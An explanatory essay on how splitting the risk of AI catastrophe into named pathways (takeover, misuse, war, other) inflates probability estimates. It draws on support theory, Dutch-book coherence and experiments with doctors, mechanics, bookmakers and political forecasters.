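# Unpacking and subadditivity in scenario-split estimates of AI catastrophe

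## What a scenario-split estimate is

Many AI researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Two kinds of estimate are common. A packed estimate is a single probability for the whole event, given in response to a question that doesn't name any way it could happen. A scenario-split estimate is a set of probabilities, one for each pathway named in the question, such as a takeover by AI systems or a war that AI sets off. Psychologists call replacing the general description with a list of pathways "unpacking".

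In a made-up example, an interviewer tries both on the same forecaster. On Monday he asks her for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and she answers 9%. On Tuesday he asks for four chances with the same deadline: AI systems take over (6%), people misuse AI to catastrophic effect (4%), AI drives a war that ends in catastrophe (3%), and AI causes a catastrophe in any other way (2%). These add up to 15%. Her additivity ratio is that sum divided by her packed estimate of 9%, or about 1.67. A ratio of 1 would mean that her four answers add up to her packed estimate.

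Both answers come from one person, which matters because estimates from different groups differ for many reasons. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those figures with a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, whose answers to an adapted version of the question averaged 50.5% before the event began. The organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question, but the audience had also chosen to come, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. Nobody can tell from these averages how much the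 wording contributed to the difference.

Even within one group, the pathways' median estimates may not add up to the median estimate for catastrophe overall. Suppose three people each put 9% on catastrophe, each through a different pathway, with 0% on the other two. Each person's estimates are consistent, but the median is 0% for every pathway and 9% for catastrophe overall.

### What the percentages mean

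The forecaster's 9% is a subjective probability, or credence, which measures how strongly she believes that something will happen. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified credences with betting prices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains in detail. On this reading, her 9% means that she considers 9 cents a fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens.

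Many people doubt that numbers like this deserve much weight. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes them as "feelings dressed up as numbers", because AI catastrophe has neither a record of comparable events nor a reliable model to base an estimate on. By contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining a physical model with observed impacts.

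Track records also can't settle whom to trust. The same essay describes two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. To be 95% sure that the faithful forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another such measure.

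That is a serious problem for judging whether 9% is accurate, but much less of one for checking whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the outcome.

Some surveys ask for conditional probabilities, which adds a complication. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. A researcher might ask, "If AI does cause a catastrophe, how likely is it that the cause was a takeover?" On the forecaster's Tuesday figures the answer would be 6 out of 15, or 40%. To turn such a share into the probability of a scenario, multiply it by the probability of the whole:

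P(takeover) = P(takeover, given catastrophe) × P(catastrophe)

With her Monday estimate, this gives 40% of 9%, or 3.6%, well below the 6% she gave when the interviewer asked her directly. Shares across a complete list should add up to 100% whatever the total risk, so a survey that collects only shares cannot reveal a gap like the one between 9% and 15%.

### Why the parts must add up to the whole

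A partition is a list of scenarios that do not overlap and together cover the whole event. The interviewer meant his four items to form a partition. AI could also cause a catastrophe in ways other than takeover, misuse and war, so he included a catch-all, "any other way". Without it, a total below the packed estimate might only mean that the list was incomplete.

For a partition, the arithmetic follows from one of the basic axioms of probability: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Applying the rule repeatedly to the four scenarios gives:

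P(catastrophe) = P(takeover) + P(misuse) + P(war) + P(other)

Credences that satisfy the axioms are called coherent. The forecaster's credences are incoherent if the four scenarios form a partition and she holds all five credences at once. On the betting interpretation, this means a bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. He sells her a $1 ticket on each of the four scenarios at her own prices, for 15 cents in total, and buys from her a $1 ticket on catastrophe in general for 9 cents. If no catastrophe occurs, all the tickets are worthless. If one does occur, exactly one of her four tickets pays her $1, and she owes the bookmaker $1 on the ticket she sold him. She loses 6 cents either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

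How much this argument proves is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she could refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would hand her a guaranteed profit. Bets on human extinction would also be hard to collect. So the argument does not show that incoherent people lose money. Here it only has to illustrate the weaker point that 9% and 15% cannot both be her probability for the same event.

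Coherence requires the two estimates to match, but it doesn't determine which one she should change. She could raise the packed estimate to 15%, cut the scenarios until they total 9%, or adjust both to a figure in between. Any of these would make her estimates coherent, but they could still be badly wrong.

### Two meanings of "subadditive"

Psychologists call a judgment subadditive when someone judges the whole to be less likely than the sum of its separately judged parts. The forecaster's judgment is an example, because she gave 9% to the whole and a total of 15% to the four scenarios. If the scenarios had added up to only 6%, her judgment would have been superadditive, meaning that she judged the whole to be more likely than the sum of its parts.

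Unfortunately, mathematicians use "subadditive" for something else, and what they mean by it is no mistake. A course page from NPTEL, an Indian online teaching programme, lists "finite sub-additivity" among the properties of every probability measure:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The chance that at least one of several events happens can be less than the sum of their separate chances, because the events may overlap. Suppose there is a 4% chance of catastrophic misuse, a 3% chance of a catastrophic war, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that counts as both. The chance of at least one is then 6%, since adding 4 and 3 counts the shared 1% twice. When the events cannot overlap, the chance of at least one equals the sum. In psychology, "subadditivity" means that people's estimate for the whole is lower than the sum of their estimates for its parts when the two should be equal.

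Overlap between the pathways could in principle make the forecaster's estimates consistent. The catch-all excludes the named pathways by definition, so its 2 points can't overlap with theirs. That leaves 7 points of her packed 9% for takeover, misuse and war together, and takeover accounts for 6 of them. All but one point of the risk from misuse and war would therefore have to come from catastrophes that are also AI takeovers. Somebody might hold that view, and an interviewer could ask her whether she does.

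A superadditive judgment rates the whole as more likely than the sum of its parts. If the list covers every way the event could happen, such a judgment is always incoherent, whether or not the parts overlap.

### Where the gap can come from

There are three possible explanations for the extra 6 points, and they have different implications for what to do with the numbers.

The questions may not match, either because the scenarios overlap, as above, or because together they describe a different event from the one in the packed question. Perhaps on Monday she took "catastrophe" to mean extinction, but on Tuesday she included a war that killed a tenth of humanity. The questions could also have different deadlines. In these cases both of her answers can be right, and the mistake was made by whoever wrote the questions.

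Or she may have understood both questions to cover the same event, learned nothing between Monday and Tuesday, and still judged the risk higher once she saw the pathways spelled out. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out to explain this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If this is what happened, either at least one of her answers misstates what she believes or she had no settled belief about the risk.

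The remaining possibility is that she learned something from the list. She may never have considered that AI could drive a war, then found the idea plausible when she read it. In that case, she answered honestly both times, with 9% on Monday and 15% on Tuesday. The rule about adding up applies to beliefs a person holds at one time, and she had a decent reason to change her mind between the two answers. If the interviewer wants her current view, he should use the later figure.

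These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose she had read about AI and war years ago and the list just reminded her of it. Strictly speaking, she has gained no new information, but her Monday answer left out something she would have wanted to include. More than one explanation can also apply to the same set of answers. For example, a couple of points might come from overlap and the rest from the wording.

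### Why it matters

A journalist who has only the Monday interview will report 9%, and one who has only the Tuesday interview will report 15%, even if the wording alone made the difference and the forecaster's view of AI didn't change. The unreliability essay gives 10% over a few decades as an example of a risk that would obviously be high enough to make the issue a top priority for society. A reader who treated 10% as a threshold would place her below it based on Monday's figure and above it based on Tuesday's.

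Not every disagreement about AI risk comes from the questions, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 as 3%, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. That roughly eightfold difference is far larger than the invented forecaster's ratio of 1.67, and it arose between people taking part in the same exercise. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

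Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who co-authored those results, had written about the adding-up problem before the tournament began. In March 2022 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity. They proposed training participants in simulated worlds, partly to teach them to avoid "sub-additivity traps", in which a forecaster gives a set of outcomes a lower probability than the combined probability of the exclusive and exhaustive parts that make it up. They argued that checks on logical consistency are especially valuable when accuracy is hard to measure and even careful judges can be erratic, and that both conditions hold for extreme events with probabilities close to zero.

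Elsewhere in the plan, Karger and colleagues also warned that people tend to give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and to underweight or ignore them otherwise. A list of catastrophe scenarios is a series of such questions. They based this warning and their proposal for training on general research into judgment, including Tversky and Koehler's theory, not on a measured gap in anyone's estimates of AI risk.

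Their own illustrations also show how easy it is to misdiagnose the problem. In one, a forecaster thinks war is less likely over the next three years than in years one, two and three taken separately. The other compares war anywhere in the world with war in each region. Giving any single year or region a higher probability than the whole is always an error. If only the sum is higher, the forecaster may not have made an error, because wars can break out in two regions or in two different years, and the sum counts those futures twice. Asking where or when the first war will start would remove the overlap.

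## What support theory predicts when an event is split

If the forecaster's 9% and 15% differ only because of the wording, *Support Theory* would explain the difference by proposing that she finds the fuller description more convincing. "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI causes a catastrophe through a takeover, misuse, a war or in some other way" cover the same futures, but the second prompts her to consider specific ways a catastrophe could happen.

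### Support

The theory calls each description a hypothesis and gives each hypothesis A a number, s(A), called its support. This number represents how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging it. Support can come from data or from an impression (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*). For example, someone judging whether a death was a homicide might use the local homicide rate, while someone guessing whether a student is studying engineering might go by how closely the student matches the stereotype of an engineer.

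A probability question sets the hypothesis it asks about, called the focal hypothesis, against an alternative. According to the theory, the answer is the focal hypothesis's share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here P(A, B) means the judged probability that A is true rather than B, assuming exactly one of them is. If "catastrophe" has support 1 and "no catastrophe" has support 4, the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/5, or 20%. Only the ratio between the two supports matters, so doubling both would leave the probability at 20%.

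So far nothing in the formula conflicts with ordinary probability. The conflict comes from a second assumption, about what happens to support when a description lists its parts. If A1 and A2 do not overlap and together cover everything in A, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Koehler and colleagues illustrate this with homicide. Let A be "homicide", A1 "homicide by an acquaintance" and A2 "homicide by a stranger". Every homicide is one or the other, so all three expressions in the chain concern the same deaths.

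The first inequality, called implicit subadditivity, compares two wordings of a single question. "Homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" receives at least as much support as "homicide". This effect has two proposed causes. The list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may make possibilities they already had in mind more salient, so that these count for more. The first cause would apply if on Monday a forecaster forgot about war, and the second if she thought of it but passed over it quickly.

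Under the second inequality, two questions that ask about each kind of homicide separately draw at least as much total support as one question that lists both. This is explicit subadditivity. The 1994 theory instead assumed that a listed description receives exactly the sum of its parts' support. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky dropped that assumption in a 1997 revision, *Unpacking, repacking, and anchoring*, and proposed two explanations. People may read a list and then merge the items back into one general idea (repacking), or they may estimate one item and adjust that figure too little for the rest (anchoring).

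Both inequalities describe a general tendency, with exceptions. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which listing an event's details often made it seem less likely.

Koehler and colleagues also speculated that people judge a packed hypothesis by forming one composite picture of it and asking how well the evidence fits that picture, rather than by adding up the evidence for each part. Suppose four employees are the only suspects in a shop burglary, and the burglar had a key, which points equally to all four. Someone judging whether the first employee did it may treat the key as equally good evidence for "him" and for "one of the others", although the others are three people. The composite may also leave out details that belong to only one of the three, such as being left-handed.

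People may even judge a broad category by little more than the best example that comes to mind. In one experiment, students rated how closely a course such as French literature was related to each of four social sciences, and to the social sciences as a whole. For three of the four courses, the rating for the whole was closer to the highest individual rating than to the average. French literature scored 3.36 out of 10 for the social sciences as a whole and 3.50 for sociology, its closest match. If people judge "AI catastrophe" the same way, a packed estimate might mostly reflect whichever pathway they find most plausible.

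### Why two answers can add up when four do not

If the forecaster gives one probability for catastrophe and another for no catastrophe, the theory predicts that they will sum to 100%, because the same two support values appear in both questions:

P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)] + s(B) / [s(A) + s(B)] = 1

Support theory predicts that the judged probabilities of catastrophe and survival will add up to 100%, no matter how much support "catastrophe" loses when its scenarios aren't listed separately, because it loses the same amount in both questions. An interviewer therefore can't detect this loss by also asking for the probability of survival. Answers of 9% and 91% add up to 100%, and so do 15% and 85%.

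With three or more hypotheses, each question has a different packed alternative. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty and the evidence against each has support 1. When people judge the first suspect, they compare him with "one of the other two". Those two would have a total support of 2 if people judged them separately, but packed together they might have only 1. People would then give the first suspect a 1/2 probability of guilt. The same happens with the second and third suspects, so the three probabilities total 150%.

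Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, argue that the excess comes from the packing of the alternatives, not from a tendency to favour whatever a question asks about. Such a tendency should also inflate judgments that set one single hypothesis against another, but the two probabilities in those pairs typically sum to 1.

The evidence from pairs is weaker than it looks, though. Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty*, points out that someone who must put a number on one of two hypotheses is in effect dividing a 100-point scale between them. This draws attention to the alternative, so the response format could make the answers sum to 100% even if people would otherwise neglect it. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and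 Evidence Judgment*, also report that pairs summed to more than 100% in some experiments and less in others.

### The discount weight in an AI example

Koehler and colleagues use a discount weight, w, to measure how much support a hypothesis loses by being packed. The weight is the packed hypothesis's support divided by the total support its parts have when people judge them separately. A w of 1 means that packing makes no difference, and a w of 0.5 means that it halves the support.

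Suppose a forecaster divides AI catastrophe into five pathways that don't overlap and together cover every case. Each pathway has support 2 when the forecaster is asked about it alone, "no catastrophe" has support 90, and w is 0.5. A single question that lists all five pathways has support 8. These numbers are invented, and the theory requires only that the 8 lie between the packed support of 5 and the full sum of 10.

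| What the question asks about | Focal support | Alternative support | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI catastrophe" | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 90 | 5/95 = 5.3% |
| All five pathways, listed in one question | 8 | 90 | 8/98 = 8.2% |
| Each pathway in its own question | 2 | 90 + 0.5 × 8 = 94 | 2/96 = 2.1% each, 10.4% in total |

Going from the first row to the second adds about 3 points, all from implicit subadditivity. Asking separate questions adds roughly 2 more. Most of that second increase is explicit subadditivity, because the pathways now have their full combined support of 10. The small remainder arises because, when the forecaster judges takeover, the other four pathways are part of the alternative, where they count for 4 instead of 8. Without that discount, each answer would be 2/100 and the total would be exactly 10%. The 1994 version of the theory would also predict 10% for the single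 question listing all five pathways, since it didn't allow explicit subadditivity.

The additivity ratio in this example is 10.4 divided by 5.3, or about 1.98. It is no coincidence that this is almost exactly 1/w. Write S for the pathways' combined support and N for the support of "no catastrophe". The packed estimate is wS / (wS + N). If N is much larger than S, this is close to wS/N, because the catastrophe term adds very little to the bottom of the fraction. For the same reason, each separate answer is close to the pathway's own support divided by N, and together they come to about S/N. Dividing one by the other gives:

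additivity ratio ≈ (S/N) / (wS/N) = 1/w

When catastrophe seems unlikely, "no catastrophe" makes up nearly all of the alternative in every question, so discounting the rival pathways has little effect. When catastrophe seems more likely, the ratio falls somewhat below 1/w. With the same five pathways and a support of only 5 for "no catastrophe", the packed estimate would be 50% and the separate answers would total 91%, a ratio of 1.82.

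The forecaster with 9% and 15% has a ratio of 1.67, which corresponds to a w of about 0.6 if packing explains the whole 6-point gap. If overlapping scenarios explain some of the gap, her w is closer to 1.

The value of w depends on the list of scenarios as well as on the forecaster. "AI takeover", for example, is a packed description that an interviewer could split into sudden and gradual takeover. Suppose the interviewer splits all five pathways in two and each of the ten new scenarios again has support 2. With the rival scenarios still at half weight, each answer becomes 2/101 and the total rises to 19.8%. The packed estimate stays at 5.3%, so w is 0.25 for the longer list. Support theory gives no rule for when to stop splitting.

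The example also assumes that "no catastrophe" keeps its full support of 90 when it is one part of a packed alternative such as "no AI takeover". It might not. Brenner and Koehler refined the theory by giving each part of a packed alternative its own discount, which they call a local weight. In the example, "no catastrophe" has a local weight of 1 and each rival pathway has 0.5. If the local weight of "no catastrophe" were 0.8, each separate answer would be 2/78 and the total would reach 12.8%. The ratio would then be about 2.4, above 1/w. In four experiments, Brenner and Koehler found that local weights varied both with the part itself and with the packed alternative it belonged to, so a single w is a simplification. (Splitting "no catastrophe" into different ways of surviving would push the estimate for catastrophe down, for the same reason that splitting catastrophe pushes it up.)

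### The first experiments

The best-known demonstration concerns causes of death in the United States. One group of participants put the probability of death from a natural cause at 58%. Others gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes, which total 73%, or 1.26 times the first group's estimate. Natural causes consist of exactly these three categories, so overlap can't explain the difference.

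A sceptic could say that the participants were being reasonable. When a researcher asks about heart attacks in particular, a sensible person might infer that the researcher knows they are common, and answer accordingly. On this view, no theory of packed and unpacked support is needed to explain the participants' answers.

Tversky and Koehler tested this with telephone numbers. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples who have exactly as many children as the last digit of the participant's own phone number. A participant whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated the share of couples with three children. Nobody could take the digit as a hint, because the researchers had not chosen it. The estimates for the digits 0 to 9 totaled more than 100%, which the true percentages cannot do because each couple has only one number of children.

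The phone-digit experiment shows that subadditive judgments can occur without hints, but hints may still contribute to them. A survey item about AI-driven war written by an AI risk researcher gives respondents some reason to think that at least one informed person takes the idea seriously. The experiment also tested only separate questions about single values, so people might still take hints from a list inside one question.

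Koehler and colleagues then measured how far totals could exceed 100% when exactly one of four answers had to be right. They told 115 students and staff at Stanford University that various students each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. In each of 16 questions, participants saw one course that a student had taken and judged the probability of one major, so that each participant judged all four majors for each of four courses. The instructions said that giving 35% to one major meant giving 65% to the other three combined. To avoid prompting people to make their answers add up, the researchers mixed the questions and changed the student's name each time.

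The four majors still totalled between 142% and 218% on average, depending on the course. Only seven of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. These totals came from individual people, so they are closer to the forecaster's case than the cause-of-death estimates, where different groups judged the whole and the parts. They measure something slightly different from her additivity ratio, however, because the researchers told participants that the whole was certain instead of asking them to estimate it.

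Another of their experiments varied the description of the alternative. Some of the 182 students judged the probability that Greg majored in economics "rather than another social science". For the rest, the three other majors were named. When the alternative was packed, the probabilities for the four majors added up to between 138% and 188%, depending on which person was described. When the alternatives were named, the totals fell to between 127% and 159%. The theory predicts this drop because naming the alternatives should increase their support.

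The totals still exceeded 100% when the question named every alternative. Under the 1994 version of support theory, the support for a fully listed alternative equals the sum of its parts' support, so the totals should have been exactly 100%. This result favours the 1997 revision, although only 31 people saw the named alternatives.

In an AI survey, naming the other pathways in each question would probably have a much smaller effect. In the worked example, it could raise the support for the alternative from 94 to at most 98, which would cut the total from 10.4% to 10%. The effect is small because "no catastrophe" makes up most of the alternative, and that possibility is already obvious in the question about takeover.

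Tversky and Koehler also found that judgments are less subadditive when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate the probability of a single case. Koehler and colleagues saw the same difference among 170 undergraduates. For students who had taken statistics, probabilities for the four majors totalled 187%, while estimates of the share of the class in each major totalled 161%. For those who had taken French literature, the totals were 157% and 111%. AI risk forecasters have no class of similar cases to count, so they have to judge a single future, which is the kind of judgment that was more subadditive in these studies.

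### Why more evidence can make the totals worse

The suspects in a murder mystery all tend to look guiltier as the story goes on. Koehler and colleagues used this by adapting a case from P. D. James's novel *Devices and Desires* and writing a second story about embezzlement. Each story had four suspects, exactly one of them guilty. Sixty participants judged the probability of guilt for two suspects in each story, first after reading a short description of everyone's motives and again after reading more incriminating evidence.

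In the murder case, the average probabilities for the four suspects totalled 143% on the weak evidence and 181% on the strong evidence. In the embezzlement case, the total rose from 167% to 194%. Only the artist in the murder case was judged less likely to be guilty, dropping from 37% to 30% after the new evidence supplied an alibi. A separate group of 55 people rated how suspicious each suspect seemed, and these ratings also rose for everyone except the artist.

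Each participant judged only two suspects, so these totals combine averages from different people. This is less of a problem than it was with medians, because averages over comparable groups add up if the individual judgments do.

The researchers call this rise the enhancement effect. When evidence fits all the hypotheses better, support for each increases, and the judged probabilities rise together even though they should still total 100%. An earlier experiment by Robinson and Hastie (1985) suggests how this happens. Participants judged every suspect after each clue, which should have made it easy to notice a total above 100%. They mostly raised the probability of the suspect the clue pointed to and left the others unchanged. Koehler and colleagues estimated from the published graph that the totals were about 150% with no clues implying guilt, 250% with two and 430% with four.

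More evidence doesn't always raise the total. In a 1988 study by Peterson and Pitz, participants judged how likely a baseball team's number of wins was to fall into a low, middle or high range. The sum of the three probabilities grew from 126% with one statistic about the team to 186% with three, but only when the statistics pointed in different directions. Strong batting suggested a winning season and weak pitching a losing one, so each new statistic made a different range more plausible.

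In the murder case, any rise in the total is an error because the suspects' probabilities must always sum to 100%. The pathways to AI catastrophe have no such fixed total, so if new evidence makes takeover, misuse and war all look more likely, their sum should rise and the probability of "no catastrophe" should fall by the same amount. A higher sum after a year of alarming news is therefore a sign of the enhancement effect only if the forecaster's separate estimate for "no catastrophe" did not fall with it.

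To explain the effect, Koehler and colleagues made the discount weight depend on the focal hypothesis:

w = 1 − βs(A)

Here s(A) is the support for the hypothesis in the question, w is the weight on its packed alternative, and β is a positive number that the researchers estimate from the data. The stronger the evidence against one suspect, the less inclined people are to think through the others one at a time, and the further w falls below 1. If w were constant, raising every suspect's support by the same factor would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios of support. Under this formula, w falls as support rises, so every suspect's probability goes up.

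To test the formula on the college majors, Koehler and colleagues had a second group rate how closely each course was related to each major, and used the ratings as support values. The best fit had β = 0.107. One judgment was the probability that a student who had taken statistics was majoring in sociology. Sociology had a rating of 6.76, so w is 1 − 0.107 × 6.76, or 0.28. The other three majors had a combined rating of 22.28, which the discount reduces to about 6.2. The formula therefore predicts 6.76 / (6.76 + 6.2), or 52%, which matches participants' average answer. For economics, which had a rating of 8.73, the formula gives the other majors almost no weight and predicts 87%, but the average answer was 66%.

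Over all 16 combinations of course and major, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual answers, compared with 0.62 for a constant w. In the crime stories, the formula's predictions again had the higher correlation, but they missed by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.9 for the constant weight, and the data were compatible with β being zero. It seems plausible that w falls as the focal hypothesis gains support, but there is less reason to be confident that it falls in an exact straight line.

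If the formula carried over to AI catastrophe, forecasters who consider catastrophe least likely should show the largest additivity ratios, which a survey could check. "Catastrophe" is the packed alternative to "no catastrophe", so the stronger the case for survival seems, the more heavily people should discount the pathways to catastrophe. Setting β to 1/180 gives the worked example's w of 0.5 when "no catastrophe" has support 90. For someone who gives "no catastrophe" support of only 60, w rises to 0.67. With the pathways unchanged and the formula applied to every question, the additivity ratio then falls from about 1.9 to about 1.4. This is a large extrapolation, because Koehler and colleagues fitted the formula to judgments about college majors and fictional suspects, none of which were nearly as unlikely as many forecasters consider an AI catastrophe.

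### Which answer is closer to the truth

Support theory predicts that people will give inconsistent answers, but not which answers will be more accurate, and the experimental results are mixed. About nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes, so the 73% that came from adding up the parts was closer to the truth than the packed 58%. In the murder case, the correct total was 100%, but the answers to separate questions added up to 143% even with the weak evidence.

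Splitting an event can raise a forecaster's total for different reasons. If it reminded her of a pathway she had forgotten, that is a good reason to prefer the higher figure. If it only made the pathways more salient, the increase is harder to interpret. She may have neglected real risks in her original estimate, or she may have given too much weight to remote ones in the split estimate because a question drew her attention to each. Support theory's formula can't distinguish these cases, because in all of them s(A), the support for the unsplit event, is lower than the sum of the support for its parts.

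## How large the effect is, when it reverses and how else it is explained

Many participants in those first experiments were students judging college majors or invented crimes. People who study AI risk for a living know their subject better and may not need a list to remind them what could go wrong, but mechanics, doctors, bookmakers and political analysts all show some version of the effect in their own fields.

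### Experts judging their own field

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". One group saw the full tree, imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three branches removed.

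Cars that would have gone under the three missing branches belonged under "all other problems" in the shorter tree, so the number assigned there should have risen a lot. Both the mechanics and a group of students barely allowed for the missing branches. Splitting a branch also made that kind of fault seem more important.

The catch-all in an AI survey serves the same purpose as "all other problems". If a survey lists takeover and war but leaves misuse to the catch-all, respondents will probably assign too little probability to it, even by their own standards.

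Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people put too little under "all other problems". People may fail to think of the missing faults, be unsure which branch a fault belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The first turned out to be the main reason. Knowledge should help with that, and in an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject came closer than people who knew less, though they still put too little under "all other problems".

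Doctors make a similar mistake with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others' list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone knew that the patient had only one condition and that the answers should total 100%.

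The doctors gave "none of the above" an average of 50% on the short list, and gave the same possibilities a total of 69% on the long list. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of pain in that spot, so most of the doctors had probably thought of it but given it too little weight when it wasn't listed separately.

Most of the extra 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. Surveys that ask what share of the risk comes from each AI pathway can have the same problem, because the share given to takeover may depend on how many other pathways the survey lists.

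Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The sample was small, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the total (134% to 194%) is well above 100%. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint. Forgetting is also an unlikely explanation, because a doctor considering whether a patient will live ten years would hardly forget that the patient might live five. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case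 the separate answers were inaccurate as well as inconsistent.

The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. One group of medical students in Toronto gave a patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and another group gave the same patient a 21% chance of dying, for a total of 99%.

Lists can affect decisions too. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Some read a description that ended by saying many diagnoses were possible, including sinusitis. For the rest, the same sentence also named four more serious conditions. Of the students who read the short version, 20% chose a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

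Subadditivity also appears in the odds set by bookmakers, who can lose money on their numbers, unlike doctors filling in a questionnaire. Odds of 3 to 1 against a team imply a 25% chance that it wins. Ayton (1997), in *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive*, compared British bookmakers' odds on the result of a football match with their odds on exact scores. A draw, for instance, covers the scores 0–0, 1–1, 2–2 and so on. The implied probabilities of the exact scores added up to more than that of the result they made up, and the excess grew with the number of scores.

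These odds include a profit margin, though, which tends to be larger for complicated bets than for simple ones, so they shouldn't be read as the bookmakers' beliefs. The excess may show how large a margin customers will accept, in which case the subadditive judgments could be the customers'.

Political experts had no such commercial motive. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes Philip Tetlock's long-running study of expert forecasts, in which the typical participant had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. Around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, Tetlock asked some of them whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%. When he divided the outcomes into many scenarios, according to how the separatists did at the polls, how the referendum went, what happened to the economy and how bitter the dispute became,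 the average total rose to 158%.

Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds "foxes", and people who fit everything into one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes were normally more accurate, but they did worse than hedgehogs when judging scenarios, giving probabilities that totalled 209%. One plausible reason is that foxes are good at imagining how each scenario could come about, which makes every scenario on a long list more convincing to them.

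The experts then adjusted their numbers to total 100%, but the foxes mostly did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. If branching has doubled the total for one outcome and left another unchanged, rescaling can't correct the distortion, because dividing both totals by the same number keeps their ratio the same. Tetlock later co-wrote the plan to train forecasters against "sub-additivity traps", and this exercise shows why he might have thought the training necessary.

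### When a list lowers the estimate

Mentioning more possibilities doesn't always raise the estimate, at least when they appear as examples inside a single question.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 British and American students about invented people. One was Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". These questions are logically equivalent, but tarantulas are a typical pet for a child to hate and horses are not.

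Across all the questions in the analysis, the average was 56.2% without examples. A typical example barely changed it (57.3%), but an atypical one lowered it to 44.6%.

Two more groups memorised a list of words that included the examples, then answered a version of the question that didn't mention them. Their averages were about 55% whether the examples were typical or not. So for typicality to make a difference, the examples have to be part of what people are judging, not just something they have in mind.

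In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found that listing typical examples did not change probability judgments, while listing atypical ones lowered them. For example, participants judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease".

Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people interpret a category narrowly. When asked about "a disease", people think of a few typical diseases. If the question instead lists some diseases and adds a catch-all, they think mostly of the listed ones, which may replace the typical ones rather than add to them. Listing typical examples therefore changes the estimate little, since people would have thought of them anyway. An unconvincing atypical example lowers the estimate, but a convincing one can raise it.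 The researchers found evidence for each of these predictions.

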